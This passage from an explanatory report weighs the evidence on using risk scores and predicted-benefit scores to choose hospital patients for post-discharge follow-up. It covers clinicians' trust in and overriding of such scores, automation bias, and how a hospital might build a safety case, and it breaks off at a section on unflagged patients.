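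Taken at face value, a reduction of half a percentage point means enrolling about 200 patients to prevent one readmission, compared with 33 for the existing high-risk programme in the 2020 analysis. Even the favourable end of the interval means enrolling more than 60, far more than the 16 to 23 projected in 2020. The trial did not test that projection directly, because it used a different method and included only lower-risk patients.

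If the programme multiplied these patients' odds of readmission by 0.91, as it did for high-risk patients, their readmission rate would fall from 8.2% to 7.5%. The actual result was about the same, so the trial provides no evidence that the benefit score identified patients who respond unusually well.

The trial wasn't designed to show that either. All the randomised patients had high predicted benefit, so it couldn't test whether the calls did less for patients with low predicted benefit. In 2020 the Kaiser team had proposed a three-armed trial that would have come closer. It would have selected patients by the existing risk threshold in one arm, by predicted benefit in another, and by a risk between 10% and 25% in the third.

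The death counts provide little reassurance about safety. Four deaths among 9,959 patients is a rate of 0.04%, a hundredth of the 4.0% rate among all discharges in the 2020 analysis. These patients were healthier than average, but some deaths may also be missing because the death records were updated late.

#### Referrals that case managers closed

Some patients assigned to the programme did not receive it. Case managers reviewed each referral and could close it, for example if the patient already had home health care that overlapped with the calls or had specialised needs that the programme did not suit. Other patients declined to take part.

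Case managers may have had good reason to close some referrals. They could see when a nurse was already visiting a patient at home, and such a patient would probably benefit less from another nurse's phone calls. If the score did not account for those visits, closing the referral corrected for the omission.

These crossovers make the two groups' results more similar and could hide a real effect. If only half the assigned patients had taken part, the effect on participants would have been about 1 percentage point, and at most about 3, still well below the 2020 projection.

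The team also ran an analysis limited to the kinds of patients most likely to enrol. If crossovers had hidden a large effect, it should have been more visible in this group. The readmission rates were 7.3% with the programme and 7.7% without, a risk ratio of 0.95 (0.81–1.11), almost the same as in the full trial.

#### The fall that the programme cannot explain

The trial's abstract also reports a statistically significant improvement in the ratio of observed readmissions to the number Kaiser's risk model predicted. Among comparable low-risk patients, the ratio was 0.97 from March 2019 to April 2022, fell to 0.79 during the trial and was 0.81 in the six months afterwards.

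The fall is too large for the programme alone to have caused it. Only 49% of the randomised patients were assigned to the programme. If it prevented 6% of their readmissions and had no effect on the other patients, the ratio for everyone would have dropped by about 3%, from 0.97 to 0.94, which is about a sixth of the fall. At the most favourable end of the trial's interval, an 18% reduction, the ratio would have dropped to 0.88, which is less than half of the fall. To explain the whole fall, the programme would have had to prevent 38% of readmissions among the patients assigned to it, which is far outside the trial's interval.

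The usual-care patients must have had a ratio of about 0.81, so their readmissions fell well below the expected number even without the programme.

The later figure also suggests that the programme did not drive the earlier fall in the ratio. When the trial ended, Kaiser extended the programme to all eligible patients, roughly doubling the share assigned to it. The ratio should have fallen much further if the programme had been responsible, but it stayed about the same.

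Something else must have changed. The comparison period includes the first two years of the pandemic, when hospitals admitted different patients and many people stayed away. Staff also moved some patients onto specialised care lists before randomisation, and if those patients were sicker than their scores suggested, removing them would have lowered the ratio. The risk model may also have become out of date. Statistical significance makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not separate the programme's effect from these other causes.

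#### Why hand-picked patients did worse

Before the trial, staff hand-picked some low-risk patients for outreach calls. These patients were more likely to be readmitted or die than the low-risk patients who were not chosen. Because staff chose whom to call, this difference does not show that the calls harmed patients.

A more likely explanation is that staff picked patients who worried them. A case manager may notice that a man with a predicted risk of 12% is confused about his pills and lives alone, and put him on the list. His actual risk is above 12% before anyone calls him. The calls could lower it and still leave it higher than the risk of the patients staff pass over.

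*Causal ML guides lower risk care outreach* treats the higher rate as consistent with the case for selecting by benefit. But the rate shows only that staff found patients at higher risk, and doesn't measure how much those patients gained. A benefit model such as a T-learner, if trained on these records, could wrongly estimate that the calls do harm, because patients who received them returned more often.

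### Benefit scores in Washington and Wisconsin

Sheth and colleagues directly compared the two ways of choosing patients, though without randomisation. Their study covered 9,266 people on Medicaid in Washington State, all in the top 30% for predicted risk. Until August 2024, every clinic used predicted risk to rank these patients for outreach from community health workers, pharmacists and therapists. From September to December, one group of clinics instead used a causal forest to rank them by predicted benefit. Staff received monthly lists without knowing which method had produced them.

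Only 20.4% of patients in the top third by predicted benefit were also in the top third by risk. Two doctors who reviewed the lists found that the benefit ranking favoured people with newer diagnoses, fewer diseases, refused prescriptions, missed medicines or a recent loss of reliable access to food. The risk ranking favoured people with many chronic conditions and a history of hospital use.

After the switch, patients at the benefit-based clinics had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months than expected (interval 72.0 to 113.0). The expected number was 187.5, so reordering the patient list by predicted benefit appears to have cut these visits and stays by about half. The study did not measure readmissions separately.

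Two comparisons support the result. The groups had almost the same rate of visits before the switch, and lower-risk patients, who were not eligible for outreach, showed no difference afterwards.

The size of the effect is a reason for doubt, however. Staff completed an encounter with only 31% of patients, who had 208.4 fewer visits per 1,000 member-months. Averaged over all patients, that accounts for about 64 of the 92 fewer visits. To make up the rest, the patients staff never reached would need to have had about 41 fewer visits per 1,000 member-months. A new ranking cannot easily explain that drop, but a difference between the clinics could.

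The health system and Waymark, the company that runs the programme, chose which clinics would switch, partly based on their readiness. The study's sensitivity analysis showed that an unmeasured factor could explain the whole result if it was 1.5 times as common in one group and raised or lowered visits by a similar ratio. All but one of the researchers work for Waymark, which earns its income from a share of the savings.

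The Wisconsin study asked whether a benefit score still works when the programme changes. Smith, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events*, had built a score from an older programme at UW Health in which a nurse and a social worker looked after each high-risk patient. They then followed 830 patients in a new programme, run by nurses in primary care clinics, and compared them with similar patients who were not enrolled. These are the reductions in unplanned hospital events, which include emergency visits, over a year:

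| Patients | Events prevented per 100, high predicted benefit | Events prevented per 100, low or no predicted benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Old programme | 117 (51 to 202) | 9 (−65 to 97) |
| New programme, high risk | 65 (1 to 128) | 11 (−64 to 100) |
| New programme, moderate risk | −72 (−156 to 0) | −47 (−112 to 8) |

Smith and colleagues conclude that the score also worked for the new programme's high-risk patients but not for those at moderate risk. The conclusion about high-risk patients is tentative because the interval for those with high predicted benefit barely excludes zero and overlaps most of the interval for the others. The study therefore does not establish that the score separated patients who gain from those who don't. The new programme also made one contact a month instead of three, which could have weakened its effect regardless of how well the score worked.

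Enrolled moderate-risk patients had more events than their comparison group. Nurses may have enrolled people who were already getting worse, as Kaiser's staff seem to have done. Either way, the result does not support prioritising moderate-risk patients. It conflicts with the result from Kaiser's forest, although the two programmes differ and define risk differently.

### What a hospital would need

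A hospital can build a risk score from discharge records alone. A benefit score also requires records of patients who had the help and comparable patients who did not. A hospital starting its first programme does not have these records. A hospital that has always used a risk threshold to decide who gets help has no recent untreated high-risk patients and no treated low-risk patients. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) notes that, without randomisation, analysts can rarely be sure they have recorded everything that influenced who got help, so some bias in the estimates is likely. The Wisconsin results suggest that a hospital should check the score again if it changes the programme.

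Randomising who gets help removes bias, but the estimates of benefit can still be unstable. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, tried 17 methods on two trials of aspirin after a stroke, each with about 20,000 patients. They trained each method on two-thirds of a trial and tested it on the rest. One measure they used works like an AUC for predicted benefit, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

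| Method | Patients used for training | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| T-learner with logistic regression | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| T-learner with random forests | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Causal forest | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The 17 methods could predict which patients would do badly, but none reliably predicted which ones aspirin would help. This may be partly because aspirin works about equally well for most stroke patients, which would leave little variation to detect. Follow-up calls could also work about equally well for most patients. In simulated data where benefit did vary, the logistic T-learner detected the variation when its equation had the right form, but the causal forest did poorly even with 20,000 patients.

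Kaiser had far more records than either stroke trial, which reduces noise but not bias. Few other teams have tried anything similar. Kosmidis and colleagues searched for nursing-related studies published since 2015 and found only five that used machine learning to estimate the effects of care. One used data from a randomised trial of 6,807 patients having hip or knee replacements and found limited evidence that the benefit of nurse follow-up varied between patients.

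### Passing over the sickest

Choosing by benefit can mean taking help away from very ill people. Under Kaiser's top-20% rule, about 32,000 of the 40,000 high-risk patients enrolled each year would have lost their places, mostly to healthier people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that there can be strong moral reasons to put people at highest risk first, even if total benefit is lower, and that doing so fits common ideas about who deserves help.

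The opposing argument is that calling a dying patient isn't kind if the call does nothing for them, and that the nurse could have used that hour to keep someone else out of hospital. Marafino and colleagues suggest giving patients who are unlikely to benefit from the calls something that suits them better, such as specialist or palliative care. This answers the objection to leaving these patients out only if the hospital pays for the other care. Otherwise, they lose the calls and get nothing in return.

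Passing these patients over also requires good evidence that they do not benefit, and a model trained only on readmissions can be dangerously wrong about this. Kaiser's forest estimated that the programme raised the readmission risk of some patients by up to 2.5 percentage points, mainly those who were most acutely ill at discharge. Marafino and colleagues think these readmissions may have been necessary, because case managers tell patients which symptoms should bring them back. The model would count even a life-saving readmission as harm, and a hospital following it would give the patient's place to someone else. To avoid this, the hospital would have to include deaths and other outcomes in its definition of benefit.

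Kaiser avoided the conflict in its trial by adding places. High-risk patients kept theirs, and Kaiser used the benefit score only to choose which lower-risk patients could join them. A hospital with a fixed number of case managers cannot add places this way.

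## How clinicians judge, use and override the scores

Kaiser's case managers closed some of the referrals that the benefit score produced, often because they had information the score lacked. Staff who work with risk scores also decide whether to follow them. Whether they improve on the score depends on how well doctors and nurses can predict readmission themselves, and on whether they look at the score.

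### Doctors and nurses against LACE

In *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions*, Miller, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) tested how well staff on the general-medicine wards of an American teaching hospital could predict readmissions. Over 50 days in 2015, attending physicians (the senior doctors in charge), residents (doctors in training) and nurses estimated each departing patient's percentage chance of readmission. The record system calculated LACE for the same patients. Of the 359 patients, 78 (22%) were readmitted.

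| Who predicted | Average for patients who returned | Average for patients who did not | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending physicians | 48.1% | 31.1% | 0.689 (0.603–0.776) |
| Residents | 45.5% | 34.6% | 0.641 (0.543–0.739) |
| Nurses | 40.2% | 30.6% | 0.628 (0.540–0.716) |
| LACE | 11.3 points | 10.1 points | 0.620 (0.521–0.718) |

Attending physicians predicted readmissions most accurately, but no staff group differed significantly from the LACE score, and neither the staff nor LACE predicted well.

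Staff also overestimated the risk. Each group's average prediction was between 33% and 37%, but only 22% of patients returned to hospital. At Kaiser's threshold of 25%, the attending physicians' estimates would have flagged at least half of the patients who did not return.

Family doctors, who may have known their patients for years, did no better. In *Predicting hospital readmission risk* (Walji, McIsaac and colleagues, 2021), 21 family doctors in Toronto read their patients' discharge summaries and rated each patient's risk as low, medium or high. Of 217 discharges, 32 led to a readmission. The AUC was 0.57 for the doctors and 0.65 for LACE, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.08). The readmission rate was 21% for patients the doctors rated high-risk and 12% for those they rated low-risk. For LACE's high-risk and low-risk groups, the rates were 25% and 9%.

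Part of the gap arises because LACE runs from 0 to 19 while the doctors had only three categories, and a coarser scale usually lowers the AUC. Sorting the LACE scores into three groups, using the published counts, lowers the AUC for LACE to about 0.63.

LACE is easy to match, and the best recent models predict readmission much better. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared six doctors with NYUTron, a language model trained on 4.1 billion words of notes from the NYU Langone hospitals in New York. The doctors and the model each judged 20 discharge summaries, 11 of them from patients who had been readmitted. The typical doctor identified half of those 11, and the model identified nine. Both wrongly flagged one of the nine patients who had not been readmitted.

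The model's lead therefore rests on three or four patients, and the test favored the model. The doctors judged patients they had never met from written summaries, without the bedside impression that Miller's physicians had. The 20 summaries also came from the same period as the model's training data, and the model's AUC was 0.84 on patients from that period, compared with 0.80 on later ones. Even so, 0.80 is well above any of the figures for unaided staff, although those figures come from different patients.

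Researchers have tried newer language models on a related decision, when to move a patient out of intensive care. *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* covered 398 patients, none of whom returned to intensive care within 24 hours of leaving, so that outcome cannot show whether doctors or models judge better.

### What a score adds to equally good judgement

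A score that is no more accurate than a doctor can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. If LACE's errors were unrelated to the attending physicians' errors, combining their predictions would raise the AUC from 0.69 to about 0.72, assuming both sets of predictions are normally distributed. If LACE and the physicians made the same errors on the same patients, combining their predictions would add nothing.

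Miller and colleagues tested whether LACE added information to clinicians' own predictions. Among patients to whom residents had given the same prediction, the odds of readmission rose by 10% with each extra LACE point, so a patient with five more points had about 1.6 times the odds. The increase per point was practically the same for attending physicians (8%) and nurses (10%). These results don't support the study's conclusion that LACE added information for residents but not for the other two groups, or its suggestion that experience explains the difference. The nurses' result wasn't statistically significant, probably because a third of their predictions were missing.

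In Toronto, doctors and LACE often rated different patients as high-risk. Among the 194 patients with both ratings, LACE rated 49 as high-risk and the doctors rated 40, but only 21 patients were on both lists. A clinic that followed up everyone on either list would have 68 patients to call. The study does not report how many patients in each group returned, so it cannot show whether those on both lists were at greatest risk.

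Coverage may matter more than accuracy. Although a medical student collected the forms in person, Miller's team got no nurse's prediction for 117 of the 359 patients, whereas a record system can calculate a score for everyone. Steventon and Billings (2017) make a similar point in *Preventing hospital readmissions*, quoted in The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. They say models that run across a whole population might pick up needs that clinical teams would miss, for example in poorer neighbourhoods. But clinicians have far more information about each patient, which Steventon and Billings consider essential for judging who can be helped.

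### What staff say about scores

Doctors tend to like the idea of a readmission score before they have used one. In *Intensive Care Unit Physicians' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools*, van der Meijden, de Hond and colleagues (2023) surveyed doctors at two Dutch university hospitals that were preparing to introduce Pacmed Critical, which predicts whether a patient who leaves intensive care will have to return there or die within seven days. Of the 93 contacted, 64 replied.

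| Statement | Response |
|---|---|
| Decision support "could be of positive value in the decision to discharge a patient" | 92% agreed |
| "It is important for me to have insight in the contributing factors" | 89% agreed |
| "I assume that no readmission risk prediction score could influence my behavior" | 83% disagreed |
| "I believe AI understands my work sufficiently in order to support me" | 41% agreed |

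The first statement is easy to agree with because it says only that a tool could be of value. Respondents also said how high the predicted risk would have to be before they kept a patient in intensive care. The median answer was 40% at one hospital and 20% at the other, but nobody had told them that only about 5.3% of patients return or die. A well-calibrated tool would seldom show a risk of 40%, so many of the doctors who said that a score could influence them would rarely have seen one high enough to do so.

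One respondent, a doctor, objected that the tool combines the risk of return and the risk of death in one number, because a high risk of return might be acceptable but a high risk of death would not be. Kaiser's risk score also combines the two.

*Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 17 nurses, doctors and other prescribers who used a live score, CONCERN, at two hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. CONCERN shows a green, yellow or red circle for the risk that a patient's condition will worsen in hospital. Staff trusted it more when the colour matched their own impression and less when it did not, and none of them asked for a measure of its accuracy.

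Clinicians naturally judge a score against their own impression of the patient, because they have that impression at once and must wait for the outcome. But a clinician who believes the score only when it agrees with her will never change her mind because of it. Some of those interviewed avoided this by looking at the patient again when the colour was unexpected, whether or not they believed it.

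For *An Evaluation of Clinician and Informatician Perspectives on Medication Harm Risk Prediction* (2026), Lam, Barras and colleagues interviewed 22 doctors, pharmacists and data specialists in Queensland about scores that predict harm from medicines. The interviewees wanted the score to appear automatically, with an agreed action for each level of risk and a way to override it and say why. They worried that false positives would overwhelm busy wards and that relying too much on the tool would weaken clinicians' autonomy and critical thinking. They had only heard the tool described, and several said it was hard to comment on something they hadn't seen. The same research group had earlier tried the tool with pharmacists, but poor use limited its effect.

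*A lesson in implementation* (Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues, 2020) reports a Mayo Clinic team's survey of staff at three primary care clinics before and after they used a tool for diabetes, not readmission. The team collected 45 replies beforehand and 38 afterwards. Favourable answers about the coordination of care rose from 11 to 21, and unfavourable ones fell from 14 to 3, but only 14% of users would recommend the tool. They liked the team discussions it prompted but often found its suggestions badly tailored or useless. Staff in the La Crosse readmission pilot also complained about generic advice.

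The team's other survey included staff from a hospital readmission pilot, apparently the one in La Crosse, but only 56 of 146 replied. *What's in a name?* (Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues, 2020) combines their answers with those of 37 clinic staff. About a third were excited about how the technology could help with their job. Between 23% and 36% feared it would make the job more complicated, depending on whether the question said "artificial intelligence" or "augmented human intelligence", a difference that could be due to chance.

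None of these surveys or interviews asked patients how they felt about being labelled high-risk.

### Why staff stop looking

Use of Epic's readmission score at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina has declined since the score was launched in November 2017. Sperber, Haas and colleagues held workshops with case managers, therapists and doctors to find out why (*Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*, 2026). Many staff did not know that the score existed or what it could do. Training had lapsed as trained staff left and the pandemic took priority. Residents and case managers were supposed to use the score, but more senior staff often made the decisions.

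Some case managers had stopped checking the scores because they had learned which patients tended to be red. At first, a red score prompted them to ask a patient more questions. Over time, they made those questions part of their ordinary assessment. "Now we know what we're looking for," one explained. A hospital that judged the score by how often staff opened it would count this as a failure, even though the score had changed how they worked.

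Staff also had little chance to see the score's benefits. Suppose a case manager helps 40 flagged patients a month. Ten would be readmitted without help, and her help prevents one of those readmissions. She sees nine patients return and 31 stay home, but she cannot tell which one of the 31 would have returned without her. To her, about three-quarters of the flags look mistaken, and the help seems to fail the patients who needed it.

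The figure of one quarter in this example is realistic, because the first version of Epic's model had a positive predictive value of 22% to 25%. If a case manager responds to the false alarms by skipping half the flags at random, she loses half the benefit, and the flags she does follow are no more reliable than before.

Length of stay is much easier to see, because the discharging team knows the same day whether a patient has gone home. Pressure to free beds can conflict with taking longer to arrange a safe discharge.

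Sperber and colleagues turned the workshop accounts into a simulation built around this equation:

readmissions avoided = chance that staff act on a red flag × share of discharges with a red flag × effectiveness of acting on it

All three are rates, so the result is a share of discharges. In the simulation, early success weakens the programme because, as readmissions fall towards Medicare's target, managers lose interest, training shrinks and staff pay less attention to the flags. Staff stay attentive for longer if they need to see only 3.5 avoided readmissions a month, rather than 100, to believe in the score. The team chose these values to explore the logic and did not fit them to Duke's records. The simulation also assumes no false alarms, so it leaves out one of the most likely reasons for staff to lose interest.

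Researchers do not seem to have measured how clinicians' response to readmission flags changes with the flags' positive predictive value. The nearest evidence concerns reminders in primary care. Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit, and were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. Those reminders covered many subjects and did not come from risk scores, but clinicians have to divide their attention between them and readmission flags on the same screen.

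The way a prediction reaches staff makes a large difference. The leader of San Francisco's heart-failure team told Healthcare Innovation that the team started from the view that a risk prediction alone would not improve outcomes. Staff used the team's tool for 56% to 75% of inpatients. An October 2026 review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, also finds a clear difference between tools built into the work and passive alerts. In one study it cites, covering 20,506 patients, a model's predictions triggered prompts for clinicians to discuss a serious illness with the patient, and documented conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5%.

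Differences other than the prompts probably explain part of that fourfold rise. With the prompts, the odds of a conversation were 4.4 times as high in the unadjusted figures, but 2.6 times as high after statistical adjustment. Even with the prompts, most patients had no documented conversation.

### Overriding a score for a reason

Disagreement with a readmission score can be a sign that staff are using it well. Researchers studied such disagreement in 2016 and 2017 at three Israeli hospitals, where staff had a score called PREADM to help them choose patients for prevention programmes. Nurses and doctors indicated which of 373 patients aged 65 or over were in a programme or should be.

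| | Chosen by staff | Not chosen |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 41% | 19% |
| Low or medium score | 16% | 24% |

Staff choices matched the score for 65% of patients. Among patients with high scores, staff chose 75% of those eligible for a nursing home. Among the other high-scoring patients, they chose 68% of those with an uncontrolled condition and 42% of the rest. Among patients with lower scores, staff chose 58% of those who needed social services, 73% of those who needed special equipment at home (though there were only 11 such patients) and 17% of those who needed neither.

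These reasons are sensible, and most concern things a programme can address. But nobody checked whether the chosen patients benefited more from the help, so the study shows only what staff believe makes a patient likely to benefit. Living alone and speaking the language poorly were not significantly linked to being chosen, although both could make it harder to manage at home.

Staff had good reason to skip some high scorers. The threshold put 55% of inpatients in the high group, and only 30% of that group returned to hospital. A stricter threshold would have helped only a little. *Identifying patients at highest-risk* reports a positive predictive value of 34% for PREADM at a threshold that catches only 22% of readmissions, and 43% for a later version with similar sensitivity.

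Chan and colleagues' model of a programme with limited places depends on how often staff request help for flagged and unflagged patients. Their example used 60% and 10%. In Israel, staff chose about 69% of patients with a high score and 39% of the others. If those rates held elsewhere, unflagged patients would fill many more places than the example suggests. The gap of 30 percentage points may overstate the score's influence, because patients with high scores are sicker and staff would have chosen many of them without it.

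*Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* compared doctors' discharge decisions with those of a machine-learning model, and they agreed more than 80% of the time. In fewer than 10% of cases, the model rated a patient ready at 8 a.m. but the doctors did not yet discharge them. Two-thirds of these patients left intensive care later the same day. Most of the others were stable but stayed because they were waiting for a procedure or consultation, which the model did not take into account.

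When doctors discharged patients whom the model rated as not ready, adverse events within 72 hours were seven times as common. The model had clearly identified a riskier group, but the doctors were not necessarily wrong to discharge them. They may have known the risk and needed the bed for someone sicker. In the Dutch survey, 73% of doctors said they took bed availability into account. The comparison also cannot show how many of the adverse events a longer stay would have prevented.

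A hospital can learn from overrides if staff record them. Suppose 30% of flagged patients normally return without help, and staff decline to enrol 100 flagged patients. If 30 of the 100 return, staff were no better than chance at identifying false alarms. If only 12 return, staff were using information that the score lacked. The same check does not work for unflagged patients whom staff add to the programme, because the help may have kept them at home. It also tests only whether staff can identify patients at low risk, not whether they can identify patients whom the programme cannot help.

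Some nurses in the Mass General Brigham interviews found an indirect way to override the score. CONCERN uses the content and frequency of nursing notes, so they changed, or said they would change, their notes to make the colour match their own opinion. This adds to their paperwork. It could also make the score less accurate, because the model learned from notes that nurses had written without trying to influence it.

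### Deferring to a wrong score

Staff can also follow a score when they should not. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means accepting a computer's answer over better evidence or one's own better judgement. In a readmission programme, a nurse who is worried about a confused patient might not refer him because his score is low. Her worry has some value, because the low-risk patients whom Kaiser's staff hand-picked for calls returned or died more often than those they passed over.

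In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors diagnostic advice from a language model for six written cases. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who had error-free advice, although all of them had been trained to evaluate such output critically. The effect of wrong advice may differ in size when clinicians are deciding whom to phone after discharge rather than diagnosing a written case.

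The staff interviewed by Schwartz and colleagues did not seem inclined to over-rely on CONCERN, but people are poor judges of their own deference, and the staff knew that the interviewer belonged to the team that developed the tool. They said they would rely on a score more during night shifts, when they cover many patients they hardly know, and early in their careers. Clinicians know least in these situations, so a score has the most to add, but they are also least able to notice when it is wrong.

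### Whether explanations help

Nearly nine in ten of the Dutch doctors wanted to see the factors behind a prediction, and staff at Duke and Mass General Brigham asked for the same. Developers often respond by listing the inputs that raised a patient's score, expecting staff to trust a score they understand. These lists may well increase use, but patients need staff to get better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. An explanation that made every prediction more convincing would do harm whenever the score was wrong.

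The best-known test of this is a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed the cause of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the predictions they saw came from a reasonably accurate model and others from a deliberately biased one. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model's predictions. Without predictions, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

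| Change in clinicians' accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the explanation recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, and that difference was not statistically significant. Some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the lungs, which should have warned the clinicians. An experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, which Schwartz and colleagues cite, likewise found that clinicians trusted incorrect recommendations.

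No experiment published up to 2026 seems to have tested explanations for a readmission score in this way. A list of factors might work better than a highlighted X-ray, because a nurse can check the list against what she knows. If it showed that a patient's score was high mainly because of a diagnosis group made up of planned returns, as in the Taiwanese model, she could discount the score. If it showed a blood result from before treatment, she could look up the latest one.

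The same list could also mislead her. Many of the staff whom Schwartz and colleagues interviewed wanted to know the one value that had moved a patient into the yellow or red category, as if changing it would change the outcome. Such models combine many inputs that are associated with risk but do not necessarily cause it. Low blood sodium, for example, adds to a patient's HOSPITAL score, but the score does not show whether correcting it would prevent a readmission. At Duke, some staff said they would use the score more if its factors matched their own ideas about what puts patients at risk. Choosing explanations to match those ideas would make the score more popular, but would do least for the patients whose risk the staff had misjudged.

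## What a safety case for a readmission score must show

Hospital managers need more than a single study to decide whether to use a readmission score. They have to judge whether the vendor's accuracy figures, trial results from elsewhere, staffing numbers and the opinions of their own nurses together justify using it. Engineers who run reactors and railways face a similar problem, and they deal with it by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

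### Claims, evidence and context

*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* traces safety cases to the nuclear industry. British petrochemical companies, railways and armed forces adopted them later. The writer of a safety case has to identify the risks and show how the organisation has dealt with them, rather than assume that a product is safe because its maker followed the right technical standards.

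A safety case has a main claim, smaller claims that support it, evidence for each, an argument that connects them, and a statement of the context in which they apply. A hospital might claim that follow-up calls to high-scoring patients do more good than harm, in the context of adults going home from its medical wards. If managers later use the same score to shorten hospital stays, that case no longer applies. Engineers often draw the structure in Goal Structuring Notation, which *Improving safety claims in digital health interventions* applies to digital health tools.

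Writing the argument down helps people notice their assumptions. *Artificial intelligence in health care* attributes this point to the Health Foundation, a British charity. In a readmission programme, one such assumption might be that the patients most likely to return gain most from help.

Safety cases can also fail. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. One protection against this is to write down, before collecting the evidence, which finding would defeat each claim.

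### An example from intensive care

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) presents part of a safety case for the AI Clinician, an experimental program that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The team followed AMLAS, a method for assuring machine-learning systems that starts from the hazards in the setting where a system will be used.

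They defined four dangerous decisions, such as giving no vasopressor and almost no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. Then they counted how often doctors had made these decisions in 984,269 intensive care records, and how often the program would have recommended them. They retrained the program with a penalty for each dangerous decision and counted again.

| | Dangerous decisions |
|---|---|
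| Doctors | 21,489 |
| Original program | 20,079 |
| Retrained program | 18,929 |

The retrained program did better than the doctors, but it still recommended nearly 19,000 decisions that the team had defined as dangerous. Some of these decisions may not be dangerous. Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated 54% of the time, often in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and there is no agreed cut-off for when blood pressure is too low. A hospital could not use these counts until someone had settled which of the decisions are hazards.

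The counts also show only what the program recommends on old records, not whether doctors would follow the advice or whether patients would do better. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* finds the same weakness in AMLAS and a similar template, which do not fully address how clinicians and the software work together. This gap matters more for a readmission score, which can help a patient only if a nurse acts on it, for example by phoning the patient.

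### A case for the 1,000-discharge hospital

Suppose the hospital discharges 1,000 patients in a month, 150 of whom would be readmitted without extra help. At threshold B it flags 191 patients, of whom 97 or 98 would be readmitted. The main claim of its safety case is that offering the flagged patients a month of follow-up does more good than harm. For that claim to hold, six smaller claims must also hold.

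| Claim | Supporting evidence | Defeating finding | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is accurate here, in all the main patient groups | A test on the hospital's own recent discharges | Predicted and actual rates far apart near the threshold, or a group ranked no better than chance | Head of analytics |
| Staff can absorb the flags | Daily flag counts; share of first calls made within 48 hours | A regular backlog | Head of case management |
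| The help works for flagged patients | A randomised comparison | An interval that rules out a worthwhile effect | Chief medical officer |
| Unflagged patients lose nothing | Their appointments, readmissions and deaths before and after launch | Fewer appointments or more readmissions | Chief nurse |
| Clinicians can override the score, and do so sensibly | A log of overrides, reasons and outcomes | Hardly any overrides, or overrides no better than chance | Lead clinician on each ward |
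| Staff would notice harm and switch the score off | Written limits and a rehearsed shutdown | A planted fault that nobody reports | Clinical safety officer |

Job titles will vary, but each of the six claims needs one named person with the authority to act on bad news. If a committee shares responsibility for all six, its members will tend to leave each claim to someone else.

#### Accuracy

A hospital can sometimes keep a score after a finding defeats its safety case. Po and colleagues' Taiwanese model had an AUC of 0.825 for patients going home but was barely better than chance for those going to a care facility. A hospital with that result could keep the score for the first group and let nurses choose among patients in the second, as long as it changed the context stated in the safety case to match.

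The hospital should also check the outcome data by hand. If the Taiwanese team had looked up 100 discharged patients in the original records, it would have found about 21 readmissions instead of the 10 in its first, miscounted dataset.

#### Capacity and effect

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) has published an internal proposal that covers some of these claims. Its planners wanted to use a machine-learning score to select patients in its accountable care organisation for more intensive follow-up. They expected about 6,000 discharges and 600 readmissions a year, and their staff could take on fewer than 3,000 patients. They therefore chose a threshold that would flag about 2,470, with a sensitivity of 70% and a positive predictive value of 17%.

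That fits the yearly capacity, but patients do not leave hospital at an even rate. Places for 3,000 patients a year allow about eight new patients a day. The score would flag just under seven patients a day on average, but if flags arrived at random, there would be nine or more on about one day in four. Staff would need a rule for those days, such as calling the highest-risk patients first.

UCSF's planners assumed that their programme would prevent 15% of readmissions among flagged patients, or 63 a year. They cite two earlier studies, including the Mayo Clinic pilot in La Crosse, whose published figures contradict each other. If the programme instead prevented about one in ten readmissions, as Kaiser Permanente's did, it would prevent 42 a year, and the estimated gain from freed beds would fall from $1.18 million to about $790,000. The $50,000 budget pays for software and planning but not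 for the staff who would make the calls.

The third claim needs a figure for the smallest effect worth having. At the earlier prices of $236 per enrolment and $16,300 per readmission, the 1,000-discharge hospital breaks even if the help prevents 3% of flagged patients' readmissions. If only 25% of its flagged patients would otherwise be readmitted, which is closer to what commercial scores achieve, the help must prevent 6%. The results of trials that used risk scores are compatible with no effect and with effects well above both figures, so a hospital starting today cannot treat this claim as settled and can only say how it will test it.

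#### Patients without a flag

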